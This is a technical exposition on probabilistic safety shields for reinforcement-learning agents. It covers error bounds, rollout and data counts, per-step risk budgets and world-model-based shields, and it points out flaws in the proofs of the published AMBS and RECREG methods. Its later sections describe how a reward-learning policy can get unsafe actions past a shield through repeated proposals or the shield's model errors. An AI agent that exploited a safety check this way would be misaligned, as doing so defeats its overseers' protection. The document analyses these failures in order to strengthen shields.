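At 30 steps the improvement is small, and no general bound can do better than the overlap bound. To prove their result tight, Lobel and Parr construct two two-state models. In one, the agent stays in the good state forever, and in the other it leaves with a small fixed probability at each step. A robot with a learned h of 0 and a true h of 0.003 has the same structure. It never falls in the learned model, but in reality it falls within 30 steps with probability 0.086. The overlap bound gives exactly this difference. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel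 and Parr's result that further progress has to come from changing how the model is trained, because a sharper analysis of the same error would not help.

The worst-case error can still be much larger than the typical error. Suppose a model predicts that the robot's next step is equally likely to land left or right of a line, when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the bound allows for an error of 0.4 in the risk, on the assumption that every mistake leads to a fall. If the floor is equally safe on both sides, the actual error in the risk is zero.

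The uniform bound also applies the largest error in the model to every step of the path. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma in a tighter form, which averages the total variation distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in the learned model. For a risk over n steps, the same reasoning bounds the model error by adding up the distances along each rollout and averaging these sums over all rollouts. Suppose the data bound the error at 0.0005 per step on carpet and 0.03 per step on ice. If every rollout spends 29 steps on carpet and one on ice, the bound is 29 × 0.0005 + 0.03 = 0.0445, while the uniform bound is 30 × 0.03 = 0.90. A shield could estimate this sum from rollouts it already runs, if it has a valid error bound for each state-action pair.

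### Adding the two errors

By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of its parts:

|p̃ − p| ≤ |p̃ − p̂| + |p̂ − p|

The two errors can partly cancel, for instance when the learned model underestimates the chance of a fall but the sampled rollouts happen to contain too many falls. A guarantee can't rely on this, so it has to allow for both errors being in the same direction.

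The failure probabilities add up as well. If the rollouts and the training data each have a probability of at most 0.01 of being unrepresentative, the probability that at least one of them is unrepresentative is at most 0.02. This is the union bound, which holds whether or not the two failures are independent.

In the AMBS paper, Goodall and Belardinelli build up the combined guarantee in three theorems. Theorem 1 covers rollouts in the true model and requires the Hoeffding sample size, which is 328 for ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. Theorem 2 replaces the true model with a learned one. It assumes that in every state the total variation distance between the true and learned distributions of the next state is at most some α ≤ ε/n. For any given state, it then states that

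m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

rollouts in the learned model give an estimate within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rollouts is four times that of Theorem 1, because the proof reserves half of the tolerance for model error, and halving the tolerance for sampling error quadruples the sample size. For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01 it comes to 1,309. Theorem 3 gives a number of real visits that makes the learned model accurate enough in one state.

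The δ in Theorem 2 accounts only for sampling error in the rollouts, since the theorem takes the model's accuracy as given. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the policy in the rollouts is fixed. Goodall and Belardinelli call the requirement of accuracy in all states "quite strong" and suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. The averaged form of the simulation lemma supports such a condition, because errors in states that the rollouts never reach do not affect its bound.

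Proposition 3 of RECREG requires the learned model to be within a total variation distance of ε/n from the true dynamics for every state and action, with ε no larger than the risk limit Δ. The shield uses the same threshold as AMBS, Δ − ε, and the same number of rollouts as Theorem 2. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee then holds with probability 1 for exact checking and at least 1 − δ for rollouts.

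RECREG's risk limit applies to all future time, while its check covers only n steps. The proposition closes this gap by also assuming that any action whose long-run risk reaches the limit already reaches it within n steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and is bound to collide within a limited time. The assumption suits the robot less well. Standing still, the robot falls with probability 0.0002 per step, so its long-run risk is 1, but that risk takes 527 steps to reach 0.10. A shield with a horizon that long would approve no action. The proposition therefore suits environments in which the backup policy can bring the agent to permanent safety, such as a dock where the robot can no longer fall.

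### A missing factor of two

The rollouts required by Theorem 2 of AMBS and Proposition 3 of RECREG keep the sampling error within ε/2, so the model error must also be at most ε/2 to keep the total within the tolerance ε. Both proofs include the claim that it is, but a model within α = ε/n at each step has an error of up to nα = ε. The following check of that claim appears in neither paper and needs only the formula for the robot's risk.

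If ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the permitted α is 0.003. When the true h is 0.003, a model with h = 0 meets this condition, but its error is 0.086, nearly twice the 0.045 that the proofs allow.

This example does not contradict Theorem 2, because rollouts with h = 0 have no sampling error and the total error stays below 0.09. A learned h of 0.0005 with a true h of 0.0035 does contradict it. The learned risk is then 0.0149 and the true risk is 0.0998, so the model error is 0.0849, which leaves about 0.005 for sampling error. With δ = 0.01, the shield runs 1,309 rollouts, of which 19.5 end in a fall on average. If 12 or fewer end in a fall, the total error exceeds 0.09. The binomial probability of this is about 4.8%, but the theorem allows only 1%.

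The same gap can let through actions that are over the limit. With a learned h of 0.00052 and a true h of 0.00352, the true risk of walking is 0.1004. If the limit is 0.10, the shield should reject the walk in at least 99% of checks. But it permits the walk whenever the estimate is at most 0.01 (13 falls or fewer), which happens in about 6% of checks. The same numbers apply to RECREG if the robot reaches a dock after 30 steps, because its long-run risk then equals its 30-step risk.

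The proofs make a mistake in going from single steps to whole paths. A lemma in the AMBS appendix correctly shows that the state distributions after t steps differ by at most tα. The proof then bounds the error in the reachability probability by the difference between the state distributions averaged over all n steps. For the robot with a learned h of 0, this average is the share of the 30 steps that it spends lying on the floor, which is 0.045 if it stays down after a fall, but the probability that it has fallen by the end is 0.086. RECREG's proof averages over time in the same way. Applying its own lemma about path distributions to the last step alone would have given the correct bound, ε.

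A footnote in RECREG defines total variation distance as half the sum of absolute differences, and the AMBS appendix likewise treats the full sum as twice the distance. If the distance were the full sum instead, the condition α ≤ ε/n would be twice as strict, which would remove the problem by keeping the model error within ε/2.

The exact-checking part of Proposition 3 is still correct, because without rollouts the whole tolerance is available for model error. For checking by rollouts, the stated conditions still guarantee a total error of at most 1.5ε. With ε = 0.09 and a threshold of 0.01, a permitted action's risk is therefore at most 0.145 instead of 0.10. Such a large excess is unlikely in practice, since it would take a large model error and an extremely unlucky batch of rollouts in the same check.

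Requiring α ≤ ε/(2n) repairs both results. In the example, the learned h must then be within 0.0015 of the true h, which keeps the model error below 0.045. The number of rollouts does not change, but the shield needs more real data.

### How many real visits a bound requires

The total variation distance is the largest difference that two distributions give to any set of next states. With k possible successors there are 2^k − 2 sets to consider, leaving out the empty set and the set of all successors. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed frequency of one such set is too high by α or more to e^(−2vα²), where v is the number of visits. Adding this up over all sets and over N state-action pairs, and requiring the total to be at most δ, gives

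v ≥ ln(N(2^k − 2)/δ) / (2α²)

For an environment with 100 states, four actions and four known successors per action, N is 400 and k is 4. If δ = 0.01, setting α = 0.003 requires about 735,000 visits to each state-action pair. The repaired condition, α = 0.0015, requires about 2.9 million visits to each pair, because halving α quadruples the count.

A longer horizon has the same effect. A check over 60 steps needs half the α of a check over 30, and therefore four times as many visits, but the same number of rollouts. A small tolerance also increases the number of visits needed. With ε = 0.01 and n = 30, the repaired condition needs about 240 million visits per pair.

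The published formulas ask for more visits than this. Theorem 3 of AMBS estimates every transition probability separately to within α/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, and requires

v ≥ (|S|²/α²) · ln(2|A||S|/δ)

where |A| is the number of actions. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the dependence on |S| can make the result unwieldy, and note that in a grid world with four possible next states, 4 can take the place of |S|.

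| Bound, for α = 0.003 and δ = 0.01 | Possible successors | Visits per state-action pair |
|---|---|---|
| AMBS Theorem 3, for one state only | 100 | 12.5 billion |
| AMBS Theorem 3, for one state only | 4 | 14.3 million |
| Direct bound above, for all states | 100 | 4.4 million |
| Direct bound above, for all states | 4 | 735,000 |

Knowing which four successors are possible reduces the direct bound by a factor of six. The theorem's figures would be even larger if they covered all 100 states at once, as Theorem 2 requires.

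RECREG uses the direct approach, but its proof requires four times as many visits as necessary because it applies a formula for the full sum of differences to half the sum. The extra visits happen to make up for the missing factor of two. An agent that makes the number of visits specified in Goodall and Belardinelli's proof, about 2.9 million per pair in this example, ends up with a model within ε/(2n) of the environment, so the guarantee for checking by rollouts holds. The guarantee would fail for someone who tested the condition of Proposition 3 in another way and stopped once the model was within ε/n.

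For rare outcomes, exact binomial intervals need far fewer visits than these counts, just as they need fewer rollouts. To estimate the robot's h to within 0.003 at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 294,000 steps, during which a robot with h = 0.003 falls nearly 900 times. If the robot instead completes 1,533 steps without falling, the exact bound shows at the same confidence that h is at most 0.003. Showing that h is at most 0.0015 takes 3,068 steps without a fall, which is twice as many, whereas halving the margin in Hoeffding's inequality takes four times as many. These figures hold only if the operator fixes the number of steps in advance.

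Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how far better statistics can reduce the amount of real data required for model-based statistical model checking. This method samples the environment, puts a confidence interval around each transition probability and uses all the intervals together to bound the reachability probability. The standard version uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides δ equally among all transitions. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson intervals reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.28 on average. That comparison assumed the worst case, a probability of one half, so it understates the benefit for rare events.

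Larger savings came from estimating fewer transition probabilities. If an action has only two outcomes, one estimate is enough because the other probability follows from it. If a state can be reached in only one way, the algorithm can estimate the probability of passing through it to each next state, instead of estimating the two steps separately. Combining these simplifications with better intervals gave an average saving of a factor of 1.75 when the model had to be accurate everywhere. Excluding transitions irrelevant to one particular reachability probability raised the average saving to a factor of about 90, ranging from 1.6 to nearly 1,600.

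Meggendorfer and colleagues also tested the methods on actual samples. On nine benchmark problems, the improved method matched the precision of the standard one with between one half and less than one hundredth of the data. It needed 99 samples instead of 1,560 to estimate the probability of a crash in a Pac-Man model, although the precision was only 0.17. These savings matter more for a shield than the choice of interval, because a shield needs only the probability of harm and the rest of the model can stay imprecise. The savings require knowing which transitions are possible.

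The samples in these experiments could come from anywhere in the environment, including unsafe states, but a shield that works well prevents many visits to those states. RECREG's visit count applies to every state-action pair, including actions the shield forbids, so a drone would have to steer towards a building 735,000 times. The averaged form of the simulation lemma partly solves this problem. For RECREG's rollouts, the bound needs data only on the proposed action and on the states and actions that follow under the backup policy. An untried action keeps a large error bound, so a cautious shield continues to block it. This is safe, but a harmless action may stay blocked forever because the data needed to lower its error bound is never collected.

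### Whether cheap rollouts make sampling error negligible

Rollouts require only computing time, so the shield could run enough of them to make the sampling error negligible. Dividing the tolerance between the two errors may therefore seem unnecessary.

This reduces the real data required, because it leaves almost the whole tolerance for model error. The following figures are for the environment with 100 states, a horizon of 30 steps, a total tolerance of 0.09, and a failure probability of 0.01 each for the data and the rollouts.

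| Tolerance for model error | Tolerance for sampling error | Real visits per state-action pair | Rollouts per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.045 | 2.9 million | 1,309 |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 931,000 | 26,492 |
| 0.089 | 0.001 | 752,000 | 2.6 million |
| 0.09 | 0 | 735,000 | none (exact checking) |

Dividing the tolerance equally is a poor choice when real data are hard to collect. Increasing the number of rollouts from 1,309 to 26,492 cuts the required visits by about two thirds. The benefit of adding more rollouts then shrinks quickly, and no number of rollouts brings the visits below 735,000.

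Extra rollouts can also restore the bound without changing α. A model within 0.003 per step has an error of at most 0.0862 over 30 steps, which leaves 0.0038 of the tolerance for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 183,000 rollouts, or up to 5.5 million simulated steps, for a single decision. This supports the objection that computing time can replace some real data, but it works here only because the model's own error already fits within the tolerance.

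When the model is not accurate enough, more rollouts make the wrong answer look more certain. With a learned h of 0, every rollout is safe. After 1,309 rollouts, the 99% upper bound on the risk in the learned model is 0.0035, and after a million it is 0.000005. If the true h is 0.003, the robot's true risk is 0.086 regardless of the number of rollouts, and a higher h would make it higher. An interval computed from rollouts does not account for model error, so its width does not show whether the model is wrong. The shield also cannot add simulated transitions to its visit counts, because they contain no information about the environment beyond the data that produced the model.

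The difficulty of collecting real data depends on the application. In a computer game, a real step may take no more effort than a simulated one. Meggendorfer and colleagues observe that in real-world settings, acquiring data is usually the most demanding part. Even the minimum of 735,000 visits to each of 400 state-action pairs requires 294 million steps. At ten steps per second, a single robot would have to run continuously for 340 days, even if it could spread its visits evenly. Dividing the tolerance equally between model error and sampling error would extend this to 3.7 years.

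## From one check to a whole run

A guarantee for one check covers one decision in one state, and a robot on a 100-step walk needs 100 decisions. Even correctly accepted actions carry some risk, and those risks add up over the walk. The probability that at least one check was wrong also grows with each step.

### Risk budgets

Suppose the risk limit is 0.05 at every check, and every accepted action has a 0.049 chance of making the robot fall at once. All the checks are correct, but the robot falls within 100 steps with probability 0.993.

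*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a risk limit of 0.1 for the whole run and two risky actions, one after the other. A shield that checks each step separately allows both actions, but a policy that takes both exceeds the limit. The second action is acceptable only if the agent skipped the first, so a correct shield has to track the agent's past actions. Brorholt and colleagues deliberately leave past risk out of their shield to keep the computation tractable.

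RECREG instead gives each step a risk budget. The operator sets a limit Δ on the risk of the whole run and divides it into step budgets Δ₀, Δ₁, Δ₂, …, which sum to at most Δ. At step t, the shield accepts the proposed action only if taking it and then following the backup policy has a risk below Δ_t. By Theorem 1, the total risk of the run is then at most Δ, whatever the task policy proposes.

To see why, we can divide the run into stretches. Each stretch starts when the shield accepts a task action and ends when it accepts the next one, with the backup policy in control in between. The check at the start of a stretch already covers this behaviour, so a stretch that starts at step t adds at most Δ_t to the total.

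For a run of fixed length, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest dividing the total risk Δ equally among the steps. With Δ = 0.05 and 100 steps, each step gets 0.0005. For a run with no fixed end, they suggest Δ_t = 6Δ/(π²(t + 1)²), which adds up to Δ over infinitely many steps. The first step gets 0.030, the tenth 0.0003 and the hundredth 0.000003, so the risk allowed per step soon falls close to zero.

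The theorem needs one correction because the stretches don't include the time before the first accepted action. Theorem 1 requires only that the backup policy's risk from the initial state is below Δ. Suppose a robot starts on a ledge, and climbing down has a 0.049 risk of a fall under any policy. On the floor below, the robot cannot fall while standing still. The shield accepts no task action on the ledge, so the robot climbs down under the backup policy. It then takes 99 actions under the task policy, each with a risk of 0.00049, which is within that action's budget. The total risk is 0.094, which exceeds the Δ of 0.05.

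The published proof doesn't account for this because it bounds the risk at every earlier step by that step's budget, even steps where the backup policy acted because no task action met the budget. The theorem holds if the backup policy's initial risk is at most Δ₀, the budget of the first step. A robot that starts in a dock where it can't fall satisfies this condition.

### The finite horizon

RECREG's finite-horizon assumption now applies to the step budget: any action whose long-run risk reaches Δ_t must already reach it within n steps.

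A check can miss risk that arises after its horizon. Suppose an action has a risk of 0.0004 within 30 steps and another 0.0004 later on. A 30-step check with a budget of 0.0005 accepts it. A hundred such acceptances can add up to a risk of 0.08, although their budgets add up to only 0.05. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' tests, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. With a limit of 0.05 per check and a horizon of 75 steps, it learned to take the dangerous road and ended up in an unsafe state 40% of the time. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road.

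If the run has a fixed length, the shield can avoid the assumption by simulating every rollout to the end of the run. Goodall and Belardinelli use much shorter horizons in their experiments, such as 4 steps in a grid world with 400-step episodes. They treat the horizon as a setting to increase until the agent is safe enough. That is reasonable in practice, but the evidence for safety then comes from testing rather than from the theorem.

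### Spending the budget less wastefully

Goodall and Belardinelli call equal budgets "typically overly conservative". Each check counts all the future risk of taking an action and then following the backup policy, but the shield usually accepts another task action soon afterwards, so most of that predicted future never happens.

The alternative keeps a running balance of allowed risk, which starts at Δ and falls only with the risk of a violation in the current step. If the balance is b and that risk is r, the balance after a safe step is (b − r)/(1 − r). With b = 0.05 and r = 0.001, the next balance is about 0.049, so the agent can still take actions that equal budgets would forbid.

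However, these balances no longer add up to Δ, so Theorem 1 does not cover them, and the total risk can exceed the limit. For example, an action may be harmless at first but lead to thin ice with probability 0.1 and to firm ground otherwise. On the ice, even the backup policy falls with probability 0.49. The action's risk is therefore 0.049, and the shield accepts it. Its immediate risk is zero, so the balance stays at 0.05 in both places. On firm ground, the shield can then accept another action with a risk of 0.049, which brings the total risk to 0.093.

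A valid scheme has to divide the remaining risk between the possible next states. Since the ice accounts for 0.049 of the 0.05, firm ground gets a budget of at most 0.0011. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a known model by making the remaining risk part of the state, and proves that every policy the shield allows is safe over the whole run. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the extra choices make learning harder, and in their comparison the simpler RECREG earned more reward. *ProSh* (2025) also attaches a risk budget to each state. It does not need a known model, but its budget is an expected discounted cost and its main properties hold only approximately.

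Any such division forbids some policies that would have been safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a probabilistic limit and allow every safe policy. In a version of their example, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the probability of death must be at most 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but one that chooses it in both is not. When the agent is in one room, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in the other, so it has to decide in advance in which room to allow the fatal action.

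### Failure probabilities over a run

All of this assumes that the shield's checks are correct, but checks that use a learned model can be wrong. RECREG's Theorem 2 covers this case. It assumes the conditions of Theorem 1, the finite horizon, and enough real visits to every state-action pair. At each step it allows a failure probability of δ for the data and another δ for the rollouts, so the step's total is δ_t = 2δ. The safety constraint then holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the δ_t.

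If δ is 0.0001, each step contributes 0.0002 and 100 steps contribute 0.02. The robot can fall because the shield mistakenly accepted too much risk or because of the risk it was allowed to accept, so its probability of falling is at most 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, provided the backup policy's initial risk meets the corrected condition.

A constant δ makes this bound useless on a long run. At 0.0002 per step, the sum reaches 1 after 5,000 steps, and the guarantee then holds only with probability at least zero. Goodall and Belardinelli set both the step budget and δ_t to 0.01 in their experiments with neural networks, so both sums reach 1 after 100 steps. Episodes last 1,000 steps in one set of tasks and 27,000 in Seaquest, where each sum comes to 270. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that treating the step budget as a free setting gives up the guarantee of Theorem 1.

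The operator can shrink δ_t over time in the same way as the risk budgets. This adds far fewer rollouts than shrinking the risk budgets does, because the number of rollouts depends only on the logarithm of δ. With a total failure probability of 0.05, the thousandth step has δ_t = 0.00000003. A test that accepts an action only after m safe rollouts needs less than twice as many rollouts at that value as at δ = 0.0001. A risk budget of 0.00000003 would require more than 300 million safe rollouts, even with δ kept at 0.0001.

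Other shields add up errors in the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* derives its safety bound for the run from a union bound over its step tolerances. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), errors accumulate even within one decision. If recovery takes up to T steps, a failure probability of δ becomes 2(T + 1)δ, which is 62δ when T = 30.

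### Fresh errors and shared errors

Theorem 2 counts the data's failure probability again at every step. This is unnecessary if the learned model stays fixed, because the same model is either accurate enough for all 100 checks or it isn't. The rollouts' failure probability does need to be counted at every step, because each check draws a new batch that may be unrepresentative.

Let δ_M be the failure probability of the data and δ_S that of one batch of rollouts. Over 100 steps with a fixed model, the total is at most

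δ_M + 100 · δ_S

With δ_M and δ_S both set to 0.0001, this gives 0.0101 instead of Theorem 2's 0.02. The operator can also use the difference to collect less data. Raising δ_M to 0.01 and leaving δ_S at 0.0001 brings the total back to 0.02. In the earlier environment with 400 state-action pairs and four successors each, this reduces the required visits by about a quarter.

The model's failure is counted only once, but it can do harm at every decision that depends on the same mistake. With a learned h of 0, for example, all 100 checks accept walking. An unlucky batch of rollouts, by contrast, affects one decision, and the next check will probably be correct.

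### Models that change during the run

Most learned shields keep collecting data. In its ModelBased mode, for example, RECREG updates its transition counts after every step. Each new estimate may be wrong in its own way, so the probability that the data lead to a wrong estimate no longer applies to just one model.

Brorholt and colleagues update their model and shield every 1,000 episodes by default. One of their estimators builds confidence intervals with δ = 0.1 for each estimate, divided among all the transitions. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the shield uses ten estimates, the first made before there are any data. A union bound over the other nine allows a failure probability of up to 0.9. If the shield updates every 250 episodes, which they also tested, the sum is 3.9. The actual failure probability is likely far lower, because successive estimates share most of their data, but the interval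 for a single estimate does not show how much lower.

A second problem is that the visit formulas assume the operator fixed the number of visits in advance. During training, that number depends on what the agent has learned and what the shield has allowed. An estimate may happen to look favourable when the shield uses it, much as an interval may happen to look narrow when a simulation stops.

The solution to both problems is to divide δ_M, before training begins, among all the estimates the shield might use. In the environment with 400 state-action pairs, allowing for a million estimates at a total δ_M of 0.01 requires only about twice as many visits as a single estimate. Alternatively, each state-action pair can have its own share of δ_M, divided among its first visit, second visit and so on, using the series from the risk budgets. The intervals are then valid at every visit count simultaneously,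 so the shield can use them at any time.

Updating also means that a model that wrongly approves an action can learn from the resulting accident, whereas a fixed model will approve that action forever. The failure probability does not measure this advantage. However, the correction comes only after the harm that the shield was supposed to prevent, and if the danger has a probability of 0.001 per attempt, the first accident takes 1,000 attempts on average.

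Theorem 2 applies only after the agent has made the required visits. A model-based shield may be useful before then, but the theorem does not limit the risk of the episodes that supply the shield's data.

### What small step budgets cost

A total risk of 0.05 over 100 steps, as before, leaves a budget Δ_t of 0.0005 per step. RECREG's formula for the number of rollouts is (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ), where ε is the tolerance and δ is the failure probability of each batch of rollouts, here 0.0001. The shield accepts an action only if the estimate is at most Δ_t − ε, so ε cannot exceed the step budget. Even if ε takes up the entire budget, the formula requires about 79 million rollouts per check. The threshold is then zero, so a single unsafe rollout blocks the action.

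A shield that accepts only when no rollout is unsafe can use the exact binomial bound instead of Hoeffding's inequality. With that bound, the shield needs about 18,400 rollouts to show, with the same failure probability, that the risk in the learned model is at most 0.0005. RECREG's formula also reserves half the tolerance for model error, and a zero-violation test that does the same needs about 36,800 rollouts. Both methods apply the same rule to the rollouts, so the large difference in rollout counts comes from using Hoeffding's inequality for a small probability.

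The number of rollouts per check determines whether the shield is practical. With 10,000 rollouts per check, Goodall and Belardinelli report about 27 steps per second in their small Pac-Man game. If running time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, a check with 36,800 would take about a seventh of a second, while 79 million would take about five minutes per decision, or eight hours for a 100-step episode.

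For the small environments, the paper lists a tolerance of 0.0005, a failure probability of 0.0001 and 8,124 rollouts. By the paper's own formula, that many rollouts support a tolerance no tighter than 0.049. Even if all the rollouts are safe, the exact upper bound on the probability of an unsafe one is 0.0011, more than twice the listed tolerance. The Pac-Man game also has exactly 8,124 states, so the listed number of rollouts may be a mistake. The agents in these experiments may still have been safe, but that would not follow from the guarantee for checking by rollouts.

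The zero-violation test is strict. An action with a risk of 0.00005, a tenth of the step budget, passes only 40% of the time with 18,400 rollouts. The walking robot from the earlier examples would almost certainly fail, because its probability of falling on the next step is 0.003, six times the budget.

Collecting enough real data is the larger obstacle. Reducing the tolerance from 0.09 to 0.0005, a factor of 180, multiplies the visits required by the Hoeffding-based formula by 32,400. With δ_M = 0.01, the repaired condition for a 30-step check then requires about 95 billion visits to each of the 400 state-action pairs. An exact bound for a rare event again needs far less data. If a fall is the only danger and the robot follows one fixed policy, about 276,000 steps without a fall show with 99% confidence that its 30-step risk is at most 0.0005. At ten steps per second, that still takes nearly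 eight hours of walking, and one fall would invalidate the result.

### When the agent looks for mistakes

A failure probability applies to a single check of one action the agent proposed. Some shields check every available action and give the agent a list of the permitted ones, while others reject proposals until one passes.

Suppose that all ten candidate actions in some state are unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent check. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If one does, the agent takes an unsafe action, even though each check had only the 5% chance of error it was allowed. With the 18 actions of an Atari game, the probability rises to 60%.

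Repeated proposals have the same effect over time. If the robot stands in front of a dangerous slope and the task policy proposes to descend at every step, a check with a 5% error rate will more likely than not let it through within 14 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) describe a similar pattern in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, where the task policy heads through an unsafe region while the shield keeps braking, so that the two "continuously fight for control". They attribute unstable training results to this conflict and reduce it by penalizing the task policy for danger.

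The shield can allow for ten candidates by dividing δ by ten. For a zero-violation test, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 takes 77% more rollouts. It can also check the chosen action again with fresh rollouts. An unsafe action that passed the first check at the 5% level has only a 5% chance of passing the second, which reduces the 40% chance to 2%. The shield can store its result for each state and action so that the agent can't get a new check by trying again.

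None of these measures works against a model error, and learning makes such an error matter more. Suppose the shield blocks 99 out of 100 dangerous shortcuts and accepts one. An agent that chose shortcuts at random would rarely take that one, but an agent that learns from reward may end up using it in every episode because it earns reward. The error rate among the actions the agent takes can therefore be far higher than the rate among all the actions it could take.

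Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a task policy can get stuck on rewarding but unsafe actions if the shield lets them through early in training. To prevent this, RECREG records a value of zero whenever the shield rejects an action, so the policy learns to stop proposing it. This works well against sampling error. If an unsafe action would be worth 10 but passes only 5% of checks, its learned value settles at about 0.5, and the policy prefers a safe action worth 1. But if the shield always accepts the unsafe action because its model is wrong, the learned value stays at 10.

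Brorholt and colleagues observed a related effect in a shield that uses worst-case values from intervals. The agent visits profitable states more often, so their intervals narrow and these states look safer than unexplored ones. The shield may then keep the agent on a mediocre route even though a safer one exists.

### Are union bounds too pessimistic?

A union bound ignores any overlap between failures and assumes the worst-case error probability at every step. But a false acceptance can happen only when the agent proposes an unsafe action. If it does so 3 times in 100 steps, only those 3 checks can produce a false acceptance. Actions whose risk is far above the limit are also much less likely to pass than actions just above it. One could therefore object that sums such as 0.9 or 270 are poor estimates of how often a shield fails.

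The sum of the individual false-acceptance probabilities is also the expected number of false acceptances, whether or not the errors are independent. The figures below assume that all 100 proposals are unsafe and that each passes with the largest probability allowed.

| Source of error over 100 checks | Expected false acceptances | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts, δ_S = 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
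| Fresh rollouts, δ_S = 0.05 | 5 | 0.994 |
| One fixed model, wrong for all checks with probability 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

When errors are independent across checks and their probabilities add up to a small total, the union bound is almost exact. When the total exceeds 1, it no longer limits the probability of a mistake, but it still limits the expected number of mistakes. The bound greatly overstates the chance of any mistake only when the checks share the same model error. In that case the expected number is a useful warning, because one bad model can lead to 100 false acceptances.

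The objection is stronger when it concerns harm. An action with a risk of 0.0006 breaks a budget of 0.0005, but accepting it adds very little danger. If the operator cares only about the probability of a fall during the run, she can bound that directly. With a zero-violation test, an action of risk p passes with probability (1 − p)^m, so on average it adds at most

p · (1 − p)^m

to the risk of the run. This is small for safe actions, which rarely cause harm, and for very dangerous ones, which rarely pass. It is largest at p = 1/(m + 1), where it is about 1/(2.718 · m). With 736 rollouts per check it can't exceed 0.0005, so over 100 steps the total risk is at most 0.05, even if the task policy always proposes the action most likely to get harm past the shield.

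This takes 25 times fewer rollouts than the 18,400 needed to certify each action. It requires a correct model, rollouts that continue to the end of the run, one candidate action per step and a starting state from which the backup policy has no risk. With ten candidates per step, the same argument needs about 7,400 rollouts. In either case, it does not guarantee that each individual decision is within budget. An action with a risk of 0.0014, nearly three times the step budget, passes the single-candidate check 37% of the time.

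Averaging reduces sampling error because each check draws new rollouts, but the operator usually has only one set of training data. If those data give a learned h of 0, a robot with a true h of 0.003 passes all 100 checks but still has a 0.26 probability of falling during the walk.

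## Shields that simulate futures in a neural network

Visit counts work only if states recur. An agent that plays an Atari game from raw screen images may never encounter exactly the same situation twice, so it has no table of transitions to compute intervals for. AMBS instead uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows from each action. The network is DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2023 for agents that learn mostly from simulated experience.

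### From screen image to decision

In Goodall and Belardinelli's Atari experiments, each check runs as follows.

1. An encoder combines the current image with a running summary of earlier images and actions. The result is a latent state, a list of numbers that stands in for the true state of the game.
2. The task policy proposes an action.
3. The shield starts 512 rollouts from the latent state. Each takes the proposed action and then follows the task policy, for 15 steps in total. At every step the network draws the next latent state at random from its predicted distribution, with no new image to correct it.
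4. A cost predictor assigns a cost to each simulated state. Its training target is 10 for states that break the safety rule and 0 for all others.
5. Two safety critics each estimate the cost still to come after the last simulated state. The shield adds the lower of the two estimates.
6. The shield adds up the costs of each rollout, with later costs counting slightly less, by a factor of 0.997 per step. A violation at step 30 costs 10 × 0.997^29, or about 9.17, and an earlier one costs more. If the total is below 9.17, the rollout counts as safe.
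7. If at least 99% of the rollouts are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes an action from the backup policy, which has learned from simulated experience to keep costs low.

Each check is meant to cover the next 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. Its rollouts stop after 15 steps because prediction errors build up, and the critics are meant to cover the remaining 15. The rollouts in one check total 7,680 simulated steps.

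The shield does not check the backup policy's action. As Goodall and Belardinelli note in their 2024 paper, replacing an action keeps the agent safe only if the backup policy's training has converged. All the networks start untrained, and the agent gathers their training data while the shield is running, so there are few guarantees early in training.

### The critics and the second 15 steps

The threshold of 9.17 works for costs along a single path, because a simulated path with a violation always reaches it if the cost predictor is exact. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that something similar holds for the longer check if the critics are accurate. But a critic estimates the average cost over all the ways a path might continue, and that average can be far below the threshold even when the danger is large.

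Suppose every rollout is safe for 15 steps and ends in a state from which the task policy has a 0.5 probability of crashing within the next 15 steps. A perfect critic gives this state a value of at most 5. The total is below 9.17, so the shield counts all 512 rollouts as safe and estimates the risk at zero, although the true 30-step risk is 0.5.

The shield counts such a rollout as unsafe only if the critic predicts a violation with probability at least 0.92. The longer check is therefore reliable only when the outcome after step 15 is almost certain. The Atari experiments don't satisfy this condition, because the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25, a standard way of making these games less predictable.

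Using the lower of the two critics' estimates makes this worse. Goodall and Belardinelli do it to avoid overestimating costs, which would make the shield too conservative, but underestimating them is dangerous. It would be better to divide the critic's value by 10 and add the result, as a probability, to the estimated risk. In the example, this would give nearly 0.5.

### Errors outside the two-part bound

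The earlier bound on the total error combines sampling error and error in the transition probabilities. It assumes that the shield has access to the current state and can detect whether a state is unsafe. Goodall and Belardinelli's proof for rollouts makes this assumption explicit, because it requires checking every state on a path against the safety rule. A neural world model introduces three more errors.

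The latent state may be wrong. An Atari game stores its state in 128 bytes of memory, and the same image can correspond to many different memory contents. If the encoder misses an approaching shark in Seaquest, all 512 rollouts start without the shark and may all predict that the submarine is safe.

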